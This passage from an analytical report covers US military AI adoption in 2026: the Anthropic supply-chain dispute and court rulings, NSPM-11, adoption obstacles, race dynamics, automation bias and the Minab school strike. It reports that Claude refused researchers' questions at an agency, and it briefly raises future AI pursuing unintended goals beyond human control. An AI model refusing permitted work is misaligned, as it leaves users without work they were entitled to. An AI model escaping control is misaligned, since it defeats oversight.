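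By May the Pentagon had agreements with eight companies for its classified networks, where it had previously relied on one. DefenseScoop's *DOD planning to address compute ‘bottleneck’ that could hinder AI proliferation* lists them as SpaceX (which now owns xAI), OpenAI, Google, Nvidia, Reflection, Microsoft, Amazon Web Services and Oracle. The military's choice of frontier models grew by less than the number of companies did, because several of the eight mainly supply cloud computing or chips, and Anthropic is not among them.

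On 9 July the Air Force Research Laboratory told its contractors to report any use of Anthropic's products by 1 August and remove them by 1 September, according to memos obtained by Breaking Defense. That was almost a month before the deadline for the whole department. Vincent (2026) reported in *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October* that officials were preparing in September to move the last classified work to other models by October. A spokesperson has since told MeriTalk that the department has stopped using the company's products (*DOD Halts Use of Anthropic AI*).

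The ban therefore left the Pentagon with about seven months of work to replace a model that its staff were using in a war. The Pentagon also became less dependent on one supplier, which could speed up later changes of model. But it could have signed up more suppliers without expelling the first, so the ban itself probably slowed adoption on classified networks in 2026.

### Memorandum 11

On 5 June, three months after the formal designation, Trump signed *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), which sets AI policy for the military and the intelligence agencies. Its four "pillars" are adoption, adaptation of commercial products, assurance and accountability. Several provisions turn the Pentagon's position in the Anthropic dispute into general policy, though the memorandum does not name the company.

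Agencies must ensure, through contracts or other means, that no company can disable an AI system the military depends on, or substantially change it without the government's knowledge and approval. They must end contracts, as far as the law permits, with companies that repeatedly act against the memorandum's policies. An agency can keep such a supplier for up to a year under a waiver, which the agency's head must report to the White House within 30 days. Most of the waivers discussed so far instead let officials skip a check to start using something new.

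The memorandum also orders agencies to revise their procurement processes within 120 days, by 3 October, so they can quickly adopt advanced models from several suppliers. The Pentagon had 90 days to update Directive 3000.09 and must now review it every year. Crowell & Moring's *National Security Memorandum Aims to Accelerate Deployment of AI* (2026), a law firm's note to clients, warns that the update could radically change American policy on autonomous weapons. That is possible, but Trump's instructions call for "deliberate adoption" of systems that respect the chain of command, not for looser rules.

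A less prominent clause canceled National Security Memorandum 25, which President Biden signed in 2024, along with the guidance issued under it. The guidance prohibited some uses of AI, such as removing human control from decisions about nuclear weapons, and required agencies to assess the risks of other sensitive uses beforehand. Trump gave officials 90 days to write a replacement policy. In the meantime, other laws and Pentagon policies still applied, but agencies had no common list of prohibited uses.

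Kane and Chaudhry object that the memorandum requires assurance without saying which office is responsible or providing money, while also requiring new models within a month. They are right about the money, since Trump made the work subject to available funds, but the rest of their criticism goes too far. The 30-day target comes from Hegseth's strategy, not the memorandum. Trump also told the director of national intelligence and the Pentagon, acting through the National Security Agency, to submit standard testing methods within 120 days. He did not say which office must test each new model before staff start using it, or whether that office can delay a release.

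### Two statutes and two rulings

Anthropic sued in two courts because the Pentagon had used two statutes against it. One is in Title 10 of the US Code and covers military procurement. The other, the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018, covers federal agencies more widely and lets officials exclude a supplier immediately in urgent cases. Governments had previously aimed such measures at foreign companies such as Huawei, and Anthropic appears to be the first American company labelled a supply-chain risk.

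In California, Judge Rita Lin temporarily blocked the Title 10 designation on 26 March and ruled against the government on 27 August. She found that Anthropic's products posed no meaningful threat to national security and called the designation "unlawful retaliation" (Kelley 2026, *Judge rules Anthropic supply chain risk designation was ‘illegal and baseless’*). In her view, the government was punishing the company for speaking publicly about how the military should use AI.

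The federal appeals court in Washington, the D.C. Circuit, reached a different result on the designation under the 2018 act. It refused to pause the designation in April and upheld it on 25 September by two votes to one. Steptoe's *D.C. Circuit Clarifies Scope Of Department Of War’s Exclusion Authority Under FASCSA* (2026) explains that the majority asked only whether Hegseth's decision was reasonable, and deferred to him on national security. Claude had refused to answer researchers' questions at one agency, and Anthropic had said that a possible military operation would break its terms. The majority accepted that a refusal during combat could lead to deaths.

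The rulings can coexist because the courts interpreted different laws. The D.C. Circuit did not dispute that Title 10 requires a hostile motive or that Anthropic had none. It held that the 2018 act has no such requirement, though the dissenting judge thought it did. According to Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026), the majority also relied on Anthropic's ability to influence Claude through training and updates, even though the government had dropped its claim that the company could manipulate the military version after delivery. Almost any AI supplier trains and updates its models, so this reasoning could give the government considerable power over other companies in a contract dispute.

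Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit on 13 October to rehear the case. Seventeen former national security officials supported the request a week later. They argued that Hegseth had announced the decision first and found reasons afterwards, because he signed the formal determination four days after his public statement (MeriTalk, *Former National Security Officials Warn Anthropic Ruling Threatens Federal AI Procurement*). On 18 November the government urged the court to refuse, saying the case raised no legal question of broad significance (Foretek, 2026, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*).

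The request was still pending on 20 November. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, expects the full court to take the case because it has reversed rulings that favoured the executive in three major cases since 2018. Three cases are limited evidence for a forecast. Although the Pentagon lost in California, it can for now keep Claude out of its systems and its contractors' military work.

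### Britain's shortcuts

Britain has close equivalents of several American shortcuts. During the wars in Iraq and Afghanistan, its defence ministry bought equipment through "urgent operational requirements", and the Treasury paid for much of it from a reserve outside the normal defence budget. This shortened both the budget process and the process of setting requirements. The Procurement Act 2023 lets officials award a contract without competition in cases of extreme urgency, and has additional exceptions for defence.

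Britain has no general AI law like the EU's, so its forces don't need an exemption from one. It must still determine whether a new weapon would be lawful, because it is a party to the 1977 protocol to the Geneva Conventions, and a minister cannot waive that treaty obligation even when the need is urgent. The United States never ratified the protocol, but the Pentagon's waiver leaves the legal review in place, so the two countries may differ little in practice.

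Constantin (2026) writes in *Anthropic asks the full appeals court to rehear its Pentagon case* that the Anthropic dispute could not take this shape in Europe. That may be too strong for Britain, where ministers can also bar a supplier on national security grounds. But they must normally notify the supplier first, and it can challenge the decision in court before the ban takes effect. Ministers also have a practical reason for restraint, because most frontier models come from American companies. If Britain barred one over its terms of use, it would have few domestic replacements.

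The distinctively American features are the standing board with a general power to waive departmental rules, the 30-day target for new models, and the use of supply-chain law against a domestic company over contract terms. Hegseth had announced all three before the Iran war began.

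## What slows adoption even under pressure?

Officials can waive a test or a round of bidding, but they still need data centres and trained engineers. Kane and Chaudhry argue that the Pentagon has removed rules much faster than it has built the capacity to use AI widely. Chaudhry works for the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for tighter control of AI, but the officials responsible for speeding up adoption describe some of the same shortages.

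### How many people use the tools

*The Pentagon claims a 1,775% boost in AI use is paying off* (Rogelberg, 2026) concludes that 43 per cent of the Pentagon's 3.5 million employees, or 1.5 million people, were using commercial AI tools in June 2026. Officials usually put the workforce at 3 million, which would raise the share to half.

Later figures cover only GenAI.mil. It had almost 1.7 million users at the start of July, according to *GenAI.mil records almost 1.7M users, plans new model additions* (Kelley, 2026). The daily figure comes from *GenAI.mil attracts about half a million ‘power users’ as Pentagon pushes forward* (Harper, 2026), which quotes James Mazol, Michael's deputy.

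| Date | Reported users | Share of 3 million staff |
|---|---|---|
| December 2025 (all commercial AI tools) | 80,000 | 3% |
| June 2026 (all commercial AI tools) | 1.5 million | 50% |
| Early July 2026 (GenAI.mil) | Almost 1.7 million | 57% |
| 22 September 2026 (GenAI.mil) | 1.7 million | 57% |
| Of these, people who seem to use it almost daily | About 500,000 | 17% |

Growth nearly stopped over the summer, although the Pentagon added ChatGPT and Grok to the platform at the end of August. MeriTalk's *Pentagon Official* reports that, the day after Mazol spoke, Cameron Stanley said up to 2 million people were using it each week. The two figures can't both be right, because a platform can't have more users in a week than it has had in total.

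Half a million regular users is still a lot for a platform less than ten months old. Many of the department's staff are mechanics, infantry soldiers or sailors, who may have little use for a chatbot on most days. Some office work has changed. Michael said AI could draft in five hours a report to Congress that would otherwise take 200 hours of staff time, but he has a stake in the programme's success and gave no independent measure of the reports' quality.

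The January strategy's pace-setting projects were supposed to show progress on harder tasks, with first demonstrations due in July 2026 (Forecast International, *The U.S. DoD's AI Acceleration Strategy*, 2026). According to Kane and Chaudhry, the department missed that deadline and had said nothing about the projects' status by August. Some of the work is sensitive, so the department could have held a demonstration without announcing it, but there is no public evidence that it did.

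### Replicator's target

The Pentagon had already missed a more precise target. In August 2023 it launched Replicator, an initiative to field "multiple thousands" of cheap autonomous drones and boats within two years. It aimed to offset China's larger numbers of ships and missiles with expendable machines.

By summer 2025, Replicator had fielded only hundreds of machines, according to a former official cited in the Congressional Research Service's *DOD Replicator Initiative* (2026). The exact number is classified, but The Washington Times (2025) also puts it in the hundreds. Kathleen Hicks, who launched Replicator as deputy defence secretary, and her former speechwriter Aaron Sherman are more cautious in *Move Fast and Scale* (2026). They cite a former official who said that hundreds had been delivered and thousands more were on contract when he left in June 2025. Hicks and Sherman left government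 in January 2025 and say they don't know whether the remaining machines arrived by the end of August. Deliveries would have had to rise sharply in two months, so the Pentagon probably missed its August target, though perhaps by less than the June figure suggests.

Replicator had support from senior leaders and a clear rival to justify it, but it didn't have wartime money. Hicks planned to pay for it from existing budgets. Congress then passed the 2024 defence budget six months late and never passed a regular one for 2025, so officials had to search for programmes that were underspending and ask to move the money. They still delivered the first systems about nine months after the launch.

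Hicks and Sherman contrast this with the blast-resistant trucks that Robert Gates rushed to Iraq. A former manager of that programme credited its success to constant support from the top and an almost unlimited budget, which few programmes get. The trucks were also a finished product, whereas Replicator needed new software to make different kinds of drones work together.

Drone Dominance, a later Pentagon drone programme, ran short of parts. Only one supplier had delivered its full order of 2,400 drones by early July 2026, and Inside Unmanned Systems' *Component Shortages Slow FPV Deliveries From Drone Dominance Gauntlet 1 Winners* names only two others that completed theirs. A shortage of motors or radios doesn't delay a chatbot, so both programmes are better evidence about military robots than about general-purpose AI, although general-purpose AI has physical requirements too.

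### Computing power and data

A civilian company can rent more computing within minutes. Secret military data has to stay in facilities cleared to hold it, so a headquarters can't send its extra work to an ordinary commercial server during a crisis. According to Kane and Chaudhry, the Pentagon needs 6 to 18 months to accredit one of its own computing facilities, and more than two years for classified or complex ones. In the first months of a war, the military therefore has to rely mostly on capacity it approved beforehand.

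After the bombing of Iran, Stanley said his biggest fear was "really not the adversary" but whether computing could keep up with demand, DefenseScoop reports. In September he said the department didn't have the capacity to use AI in everything, and he wanted staff to use models sized for each job. A small model can sort supply requests about as well as a frontier model, which frees the larger one for harder work. The Pentagon also plans to build data centres on military land, partly with private money, according to a War Department article on a speech Hegseth gave in January.

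A unit that loses its connection can't use cloud-based AI, and building more data centres won't change that. An enemy will try to cut communications early in a war, and OpenAI's Pentagon contract provides its models only through the cloud, as The Cipher Brief points out. Losing the connection matters less for narrow AI, since a drone can carry its own guidance software. In March 2026 the Army announced Project ARIA, which aims to develop AI that works with poor communications, but the project is still at an early stage.

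Restricted access to data also slows adoption. The Pentagon often can't train AI on data from its own operations because it signed contracts that left the rights with the equipment supplier. Secrecy is another barrier. If an official classifies a maintenance report too highly, the report sits on a network that the logistics staff and their model can't search. In October 2026 the Pentagon started a pilot programme to manage classification with AI. The memo behind it blames outdated procedures for "dysfunction" (Lawrence, 2026, *Pentagon launches pilot program that will use AI to manage sensitive information*).

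### Old systems, new staff and testers

Authorising a model for a military network can take 12 to 18 months. A supplier that releases a new model every three months would bring out four to six more during the review. Congress and Hegseth have both told offices to accept each other's authorisations. But in a mid-2026 survey cited by Kane and Chaudhry, no defence decision-maker reported a process shorter than six months, and accepting another office's approval often still meant repeating the review.

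An authorised model still has to exchange data with software that may be decades old and wasn't designed for this. Aaron Estes, a former defence and intelligence official who now works for a security company, told The Cipher Brief that most military AI programmes get stuck between prototype and trusted use for reasons like this. Someone has to decide what each old data field means and who may see it, then check that the new connection hasn't corrupted anything.

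The Pentagon is short of people who can put AI into use. A new engineer can wait most of a year for a security clearance. Someone recruited on the day the bombing of Iran began would probably still have been waiting when it ended 38 days later. The Pentagon also lacks contracting officers who can buy language models, because they are used to fixed prices and language models are often billed by use. These shortages are a serious weakness if Ding and Dafoe are right about the need for a wide base of engineers.

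Testing general-purpose AI takes more people than testing a single-purpose system. Suppose four companies each release a new model every three months, the military uses each model for 20 tasks, and a team needs two weeks to test one task. That makes 320 tests a year, which would require about 13 teams. With one supplier, three or four teams would be enough. These numbers are invented, but they illustrate a tradeoff: adding suppliers makes the military less dependent on any one of them but increases the amount of testing.

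The Pentagon has been losing testers. Hegseth cut the staff of its independent operational testing office by about half in May 2025, and the office has since dropped nearly 100 programmes from its oversight list. A smaller office that was developing better tests for AI lost staff in 2026 to a resignation scheme and a return-to-office order. Congress authorised a testing sandbox, a team to evaluate models and a committee to oversee AI, but Kane and Chaudhry say that by August all three deadlines had passed and the Pentagon had set up none of them.

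A shortage of testers slows access only if someone requires testing first. The January strategy discourages requiring tests, so the shortage is more likely to leave staff with quick access to a model but unsure when to trust it. Some will then avoid it for important work, but the Pentagon will still count their accounts as adoption.

### Doctrine and command

To use a model in planning, an officer needs to know whether its answer requires a second check and who is responsible if it is wrong. Those answers have to come from doctrine and commanders, but the tools were introduced before the questions were settled. By April 2026 staff had created 100,000 agents on GenAI.mil. In September Stanley said the department was looking at how to change the way it integrates agents and at mapping the work they would do, according to Harper.

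Drones raise the same difficulty. In January 2026 the Congressional Research Service was still asking how many people the services would need to operate thousands of Replicator systems, how to train them, and whether the services would have to reorganise. Some observers want separate drone branches. A new branch would need posts, schools and a route to promotion, and according to Rosen's account of military innovation, a new promotion route takes many years to produce senior officers.

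The Council on Foreign Relations' *Is the Pentagon Slowing Artificial Intelligence Adoption?* criticises the Pentagon for staying in "experimentation mode" even where AI has proven results. That criticism may be fair for routine office work, but it is less convincing for battle planning, where a force that reorganises around an unreliable tool could find it hard to change back.

### When pressure itself causes delay

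Danger makes better tools more valuable, but it also makes the time to learn them harder to spare. A hypothetical planning staff needs 10 hours to write a plan by its usual method. With a new AI tool, the first plan takes 16 hours because people make mistakes and check everything twice. Each plan after that takes two hours less than the one before, until a plan takes six hours.

| Plan | Hours with the new tool | Total compared with the old method |
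|---|---|---|
| First | 16 | 6 hours behind |
| Second | 14 | 10 hours behind |
| Third | 12 | 12 hours behind |
| Fourth | 10 | 12 hours behind |
| Fifth | 8 | 10 hours behind |
| Sixth | 6 | 6 hours behind |
| Seventh | 6 | 2 hours behind |
| Eighth | 6 | 2 hours ahead |

At one plan a day, a staff that still has to learn the tool doesn't save time overall until the second week. A commander who expects the heaviest fighting in the first week has good reason to keep the old method, even if the tool is clearly better in the long run. A staff that learned the tool in peacetime already needs only six hours per plan and will use it as much as it can. This fits the pattern in the Iran war, when use of Maven rose steeply while the number of users stayed close to its earlier trend.

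Direct evidence about commanders' choices is thin. Kane and Chaudhry say that troops bypass systems they don't trust, but they give no figures. In a civilian survey that Rogelberg cites, more than half of workers had bypassed an AI tool and done the job by hand, and only 9 per cent trusted AI with complex tasks. The survey came from WalkMe, which sells software that helps firms get their staff to use new technology.

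Urgent buying can also leave a force with products that don't work together. Connecting ten drones or programs from different suppliers directly to one another takes 45 connections, while with a common standard each product needs only one. But agreeing on a standard takes time, and an official with a two-year deadline may buy first. Replicator's leaders chose their first machines, and then in their second round of purchases they emphasised software for connecting the drones. Responsible Statecraft, citing The Wall Street Journal, later reported glitches and problems integrating the systems.

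Pressure can also turn a disagreement into the end of a military's relationship with a supplier. A military that expects to fight wants a guarantee that it can use a model for anything lawful, but the prospect of its model being used in a war gives the company more reason to insist on limits. Such a dispute between the Pentagon and Anthropic led to the removal of a working product from classified networks.

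War also uses up money that would have paid for software. The Pentagon buys most of its command software from the same account as training, flying hours and maintenance. By May 2026 officials put the cost of the Iran war at $29 billion, and the Navy was already cutting exercises and flying hours. The White House asked Congress for $87.6 billion in emergency funding in June. Lackey (2026) points out in *The Pentagon's AI Strategy Has a Funding Problem* that none of it was specifically for the AI software Trump had just ordered agencies to adopt, though he concedes that some of the general money might reach it. Lackey is an executive at Onebrief, which sells such software, so he has an interest in more funding. But his argument about the shared account doesn't depend on that interest, since a commander short of fuel will probably put off a software subscription.

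### Do institutions limit the speed?

In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), the Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue that AI adoption in general is slow. They distinguish between progress in AI methods, the development of useful applications, and adoption. Methods can improve in months, but developers have to learn from real use what makes an application reliable, and organisations have to change their rules, jobs and habits before they gain much from it. Narayanan and Kapoor expect this process to take especially long, often decades, where mistakes are dangerous.

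One study found that 40 per cent of American adults had used generative AI by August 2024, but that it accounted for only 0.5 to 3.5 per cent of working hours. The Pentagon's figures show a similar gap, since more than half of its staff have used GenAI.mil but only about a sixth use it almost every day. Civilian agencies have also struggled to adopt AI. Rogelberg cites a Brookings study that attributes slow adoption in the US government to a shortage of skilled staff, caution, procurement and funding problems, and low public trust. Most of these agencies face no enemy, so the special demands of war can't explain all the obstacles.

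Narayanan and Kapoor explicitly leave military AI out of their analysis because it involves classified capabilities and unusual dynamics, so their essay makes no forecast about armed forces. Extending their argument to armies is partly reasonable, because armies have rigid hierarchies, dangerous tasks and few chances to learn from real use in peacetime, all of which should slow adoption. But a defence minister can waive rules that would bind a hospital or an airline, and a losing army may accept risks that no civilian regulator would allow.

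The strongest reason to expect AI adoption to take less time than electricity's did is that software can be distributed over existing networks. The Pentagon could give more than a million people a chatbot within months because they already had computers, and it can replace the old model with a better one remotely. This greatly shortens the time needed to give people access, but does much less to speed up changes in doctrine.

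Models can also help with their own integration by writing code that connects databases, drafting security documents or filling in standard contract terms. Stanley says that about 90 per cent of the terms in many Pentagon agreements are standard, and his department is testing AI to draft them (ExecutiveGov, *Cameron Stanley*). The classification pilot is another attempt to use AI to reduce an obstacle to its adoption.

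The gain depends on how much of a delay consists of work that a model can do. Suppose an 18-month authorisation includes 6 months of writing and 12 months of review and waiting. If AI makes the writing ten times faster, the total is:

$$12 + \frac{6}{10} = 12.6\ \text{months}$$

Even if AI did the writing instantly, the process would still take 12 months. To save more time, officials would have to let AI do some of the reviewing or agree to review less. Either is easier when errors show up quickly and people can reverse them. For example, officials can send a program that fails its tests back to the developer, but they can't make a document secret again after an enemy has read it.

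*Grounded Scaling* (2026), a paper on AI agents, disputes a different part of Narayanan and Kapoor's case. It accepts that institutions affect adoption but predicts that agents will improve suddenly once they work in settings where they can reliably check their results. The paper presents this as an untested claim and says that smooth progress would count against it. If it is right, software maintenance and routine logistics could change abruptly, but judgements about an enemy's intentions would not, because they are much harder to check.

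### Months or years?

The table sorts the obstacles by how soon money and authority could reduce them. The division is approximate because, for most obstacles, officials can fix only part of the problem quickly.

| Obstacle | Possible within months | Likely to take years |
|---|---|---|
| Computing power | Smaller models for simple jobs; more machines at sites already cleared | New classified data centres; powerful models that work without a connection |
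| Data | Data rights in new contracts; wider permission to read existing files | Recovering rights under old contracts; cleaning decades of records |
| Old systems | Provisional security approvals; accepting another office's review | Replacing software that nobody designed to share data |
| Staff | Short courses; engineers who already have clearances | A large body of cleared engineers and experienced users |
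| Evaluators | Restoring lost posts; setting up the bodies Congress authorised | Reliable methods for testing models that do many tasks |
| Doctrine and command | Interim rules on who checks a model's answers | New units, promotion paths and commanders trained in the new methods |

Security authorisation can slow adoption even when officials choose a supplier quickly. Stanley says that flexible contracts and online marketplaces have cut the time it takes to choose a supplier from months to less than ten days, but that security authorisation can still take up to 18 months. A company that wins a contract in a week may therefore wait more than a year before anyone can use its product on the intended network.

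## What does haste cost?

An official who can't speed up an 18-month review can still decide to check less. Staff then get the tool this month, while any harm would come later and might fall on people outside the armed force. Competition makes this choice more tempting, because a rival that checks less may get ahead.

### Trading safety for speed

Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman built a simple model of this temptation in *Racing to the Precipice* (2013). It describes teams racing to build the first very powerful AI, but they say it also fits other technology races in which finishing first brings a large advantage.

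Each team has a capability, drawn at random between 0 and a maximum μ. It chooses a safety level, s, between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). The team whose capability minus s is highest wins. Its project then succeeds with probability s and otherwise ends in disaster. A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0 and a rival's success at 1 − e, where e stands for enmity. If e is 0, the team doesn't care who wins, and if e is 1, it considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster.

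Take two teams with μ and e both equal to 1, and suppose neither knows how capable either of them is. Both start with a safety level of 0.8. If one team lowers its level by 0.01, its chance of winning rises by about one percentage point. Winning instead of losing is worth 0.8 to it, so it gains 0.008. But it would have won half the time anyway, and those wins now carry an extra 0.01 risk of disaster, which costs it 0.005. The cut pays, and the other team has the same reason to make it. Both keep cutting until they reach 0.5, where the gain equals the cost. With n teams, the stopping point (which can't exceed 1) is:

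$$s = \frac{\mu}{e\,n}$$

The chance of disaster is then 50 per cent. On the model's scale, each team is half as well off as it would have been if both had kept full precautions. The table applies the paper's formulas to this example and three variations.

| Chance of disaster | Teams know nobody's capability | Each knows only its own | Each knows everyone's |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting example | 50% | 67% | 67% |
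| Enmity halves (e = 0.5) | 0% | 56% | 42% |
| Five teams compete | 80% | 83% | 83% |
| Capability matters three times as much (μ = 3) | 0% | 15% | 30% |

Lower enmity between teams reduces the danger because they mind losing less. A higher μ, meaning that capability matters more to who wins, also reduces it because cutting corners then makes little difference to the outcome. More competitors usually increase the danger. Armstrong and colleagues find an exception when capability matters a lot and each team knows only its own, because a weak team desperate enough to cut corners is unlikely to win a crowded race.

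In every row, the danger is greater when teams know where they stand. A team that knows it is weak has little to lose by taking risks. A leader that knows a rival is close behind has to drop precautions to stay in front. With e at 1, a leader that is ahead by 0.3 can keep a safety level of only 0.3.

In the earlier example based on Richardson's equations, by contrast, accurate information stopped a build-up. The results are compatible because both countries in that example were overestimating each other, while the uninformed teams in this model make unbiased guesses. Talks should therefore help when they correct an exaggerated fear, but could make both sides less careful if they reveal that their forces are almost equal.

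Military adoption differs from this model in two ways. No single purchase decides the contest, and a force can drop a bad product, so there is less pressure to cut corners. But the pressure is also increased because a targeting error may kill foreign civilians and do the attacker much less harm, whereas in the model the team that cuts corners also suffers the disaster. The percentages are not forecasts, and states don't need to be in a true arms race to feel this pressure. In *Debunking the AI Arms Race Theory*, Scharre warned that merely believing in a race could lead states to cut corners on testing.

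### What a month leaves time to test

The Pentagon built its testing around systems that do one job, such as recognising aircraft, and stay the same after delivery. Kane and Chaudhry call this approach "test now, deploy forever" and argue that generative models have made it obsolete. A supplier may replace a language model every few months, and the new version can be worse at some tasks even if it is better overall. Test results for the old version are therefore only a rough guide to the new one.

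Hegseth's 30-day target for new models leaves little time for new testing. In the earlier hypothetical, where a team needed two weeks to test each of a model's 20 tasks, one team could finish only two before the deadline. Testing all 20 in time would take ten teams.

Automated testing can help. Suppose the Pentagon wants to be 95 per cent confident that a model makes a certain serious error less than once in 1,000 attempts. It needs enough error-free trials, n, to satisfy:

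$$(1 - 0.001)^n \le 0.05$$

That takes about 3,000 trials. A computer can run and mark them overnight if the right answers are known in advance, as when the model has to copy coordinates from a report. If an analyst needs ten minutes to judge each answer, marking takes 500 hours, or about a month's work for three people. But a month is too short to learn whether staff stop checking a model after weeks of good answers. Thirty days could therefore be enough to replace one model with another in a routine job, but it is very little time to test a model before its first use in targeting.

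Kane and Chaudhry use HalluLens, a 2025 benchmark, to illustrate the need for testing. Frontier models gave made-up answers to between 27 and 85 per cent of its short factual questions. Those figures are out of date, and the questions required models to answer from memory, while a model in Maven can usually consult documents. Still, the wide range means that buyers can't assume one frontier model is as reliable as another.

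In May 2025, Hegseth cut the independent operational testing office from 94 people to 46. He said that the office had been doing redundant work and that the cut would save more than $300 million a year. The armed services run most operational tests themselves, while this office approves their plans and reports the results to Congress, so the cut mainly weakens outside scrutiny.

Stanley, the Pentagon's AI chief, says his own staff test their algorithms diligently, according to Breaking Defense. They may well do so, but his office is also responsible for getting the department to use AI, so it is a poor substitute for an independent tester.

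### Deferring to the machine

People who review a computer's advice can miss its mistakes because of automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's advice without enough scrutiny. Armed forces had this problem long before language models. In the 2003 invasion of Iraq, American Patriot missile batteries shot down a British Tornado and an American F/A-18, killing three airmen. A Pentagon advisory board later found that the Patriot operated largely automatically and that its crews had learned to trust the software.

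Michael Horowitz and Lauren Kahn tested the tendency in *Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (2024), an experiment with 9,000 adults in nine countries, including the United States, China and Russia. Participants had to decide whether aircraft belonged to their own side or an enemy. After their first answer, some received advice attributed to a human analyst or an AI system, and could then change their answer. The experiment varied how much testing or training the adviser was said to have had.

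People with the least knowledge of AI were slightly inclined to distrust it. Automation bias appeared among those who knew a little, then levelled off among the most knowledgeable. Task difficulty and people's confidence in their own judgement also affected the results. The participants were ordinary members of the public facing no real danger, and the adviser was not a language model, so the experiment can't show how often an officer would defer to Claude. But it suggests that in a hurried rollout, an hour of training may give people who would have distrusted AI just enough knowledge to trust it too much.

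Experiments with language models have found similar behaviour in civilian jobs. In *Navigating the Jagged Technological Frontier* (2023), Dell'Acqua and colleagues gave management consultants a business problem designed so that GPT-4 would tend to get it wrong. Consultants who used the model were 19 percentage points less likely to reach the right answer than those without it. On tasks that suited the model, its users worked faster and produced better results. Current models are much more capable than GPT-4, but the consultants' difficulty was telling which tasks suited the model.

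In a trial by Qazi and colleagues (2025), 44 doctors in Pakistan who had taken a course in using AI received a language model's advice on six written cases. Doctors who received sound advice scored about 85 per cent for their diagnoses, while those whose advice contained deliberate errors in three of the cases scored about 73 per cent. The trial was small, but it suggests that expertise alone doesn't prevent people from being misled by wrong AI advice.

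As models improve, deferring to them may become both more reasonable and harder to correct. If a model is right 99 times in 100, accepting its answer is often a sensible use of time. But a reviewer who sees one error a week gets little practice at spotting errors. Kane and Chaudhry add that articulate advice with precise coordinates encourages trust. Others in the same headquarters may still trust the model too little and bypass it.

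### The school in Minab

On 28 February 2026, the first day of the Iran war, two American Tomahawk missiles hit the Shajareh Tayyebeh primary school in Minab, a town in southern Iran. They killed more than 150 people, including at least 123 children, according to *Inside the U.S. ‘kill chain’ that destroyed an Iranian school* (2026), a Bloomberg investigation published by the Los Angeles Times. Gulf News' *UN-backed experts cite possible US war crimes in Iran strikes* gives Iranian state media's figure of 168 dead. It also reports that a United Nations mission counted at least 178 civilians killed in Minab and in a second strike at Lamerd. Of these, 22 died at Lamerd, which leaves about 156 for the school.

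Most public information about the Pentagon's inquiry comes from unnamed officials who took part in it. They blame several failures, the earliest being outdated intelligence. The school stood on land that had once belonged to a military compound, and the main targeting database still listed the site as an Iranian Revolutionary Guard facility. Commercial satellite images show that by 2017 the school was walled off from the base and had separate entrances. A 2018 image shows painted walls, a football pitch and playground markings. An American analyst noticed changes as early as 2019 but recorded them in a system not connected to the main database.

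The New York Times found that targeting officials had used satellite images about seven years old that did not show the school, according to The Free Press Journal's *Minab School Strike*. This is hard to reconcile with the fact that the school was already visible from space in early 2019, seven years before the strike. Either the images were older than that, or the people who looked at them did not recognise a school.

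The second failure was lack of time. In late February the Trump administration demanded an overwhelming first assault, which officials say left less time to finalise targets. Staff used Maven to do in minutes much of the target-list work that had previously taken hours. Some people at Central Command, which ran the campaign, expected Maven to flag stale or inconsistent intelligence, though it is not clear why. Palantir told Bloomberg that it isn't responsible for the underlying data or for finding flaws in it, and that there is no evidence its software was at fault.

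Hegseth had also dismantled most of the teams that help planners avoid killing civilians. Their staff fell by about 90 per cent to fewer than 20 people, and Central Command's team shrank from ten people to one. Nobody from these teams reviewed the Minab site, partly because commanders had left them out of the planning. Such reviews had been routine in recent years, though not mandatory. Officials don't know whether a review would have caught the mistake.

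It helps to consider which of these failures depended on AI.

| Failure | Could it have happened without AI? |
|---|---|
| The database listed a school as a military site | Yes; the entry was out of date years before the war |
| The analyst's remarks never reached the database | Yes; nobody had connected the two systems |
| Staff drew up target lists in minutes | Probably not at that speed |
| Staff expected software to find stale entries | Only if they had software they trusted to do it |
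| No civilian-harm specialist reviewed the site | Yes; Hegseth had cut the teams and commanders did not consult them |

AI therefore did not create the original error. The case against it is that it helped the error pass through faster and gave people a reason to think someone or something else had checked. Speed also increases the number of errors if the error rate stays the same. If 99.9 per cent of a target list were correct, a campaign against 13,000 targets would still include 13 wrong ones.

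The role of language models is less clear. In Bloomberg's account, the school "emerged" from Maven as a recommended target for the first day, but nobody has said whether software or staff gave it that priority. Kane and Chaudhry, citing The Washington Post, say Central Command used Claude through Maven to generate and prioritise roughly 1,000 targets on the first day. If so, Claude may have processed the school's entry, but no investigator has publicly said that it did.

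According to Klare, officials told The New York Times in March that new technology was unlikely to have caused the strike and blamed "human error in wartime". The later account of over-reliance on Maven doesn't necessarily contradict them, since relying too much on a tool is also a human error. Military officials may want to share the blame with a contractor, which wants to avoid it. Amnesty International has asked investigators to establish how AI may have been used to gather intelligence, choose targets and take precautions, and to publish their findings.

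The UN mission published its own findings on 17 September. It concluded that the school building was the intended point of impact and found reasonable grounds to believe that the United States had committed the war crime of launching an indiscriminate attack. The New Republic's *U.N. Finds Trump Likely Committed War Crimes in Iran War* quotes the mission's view that the failure to update the database and verify the target "went beyond mere negligence" and was reckless. The mission also said that publicly available information would have revealed the school. Human Rights Watch's *Iran* (2026) had argued in March that using outdated intelligence showed a failure to take all feasible precautions.

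The White House and the State Department rejected the mission's report, which is not legally binding. Rona (2026), in *Parsing the UN Fact-Finding Mission’s Report on U.S. Strikes in Iran*, argues that the mission could have said more to make its conclusion about war crimes convincing. That dispute is more about law than about what went wrong. The mission and the officials involved in the Pentagon's inquiry both say the database was out of date and the checks failed.

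The strike is better evidence about hurried use of AI than about hurried adoption. Central Command had been using Maven for years, so the 30-day target for new models was unrelated to the strike. The United States also chose when to attack. The time pressure officials describe came from their own government's demand for a huge opening attack, not from the enemy.

### Wartime pressure and loss of control

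Minab was a failure of ordinary checking. Kempkey and colleagues consider the more extreme possibility that war leads armed forces to deploy AI that people can't adequately control. They focus on wars that aren't between great powers, and on future systems that might pursue goals their developers did not intend. This is the most speculative of their three main claims, and they decline to quantify it.

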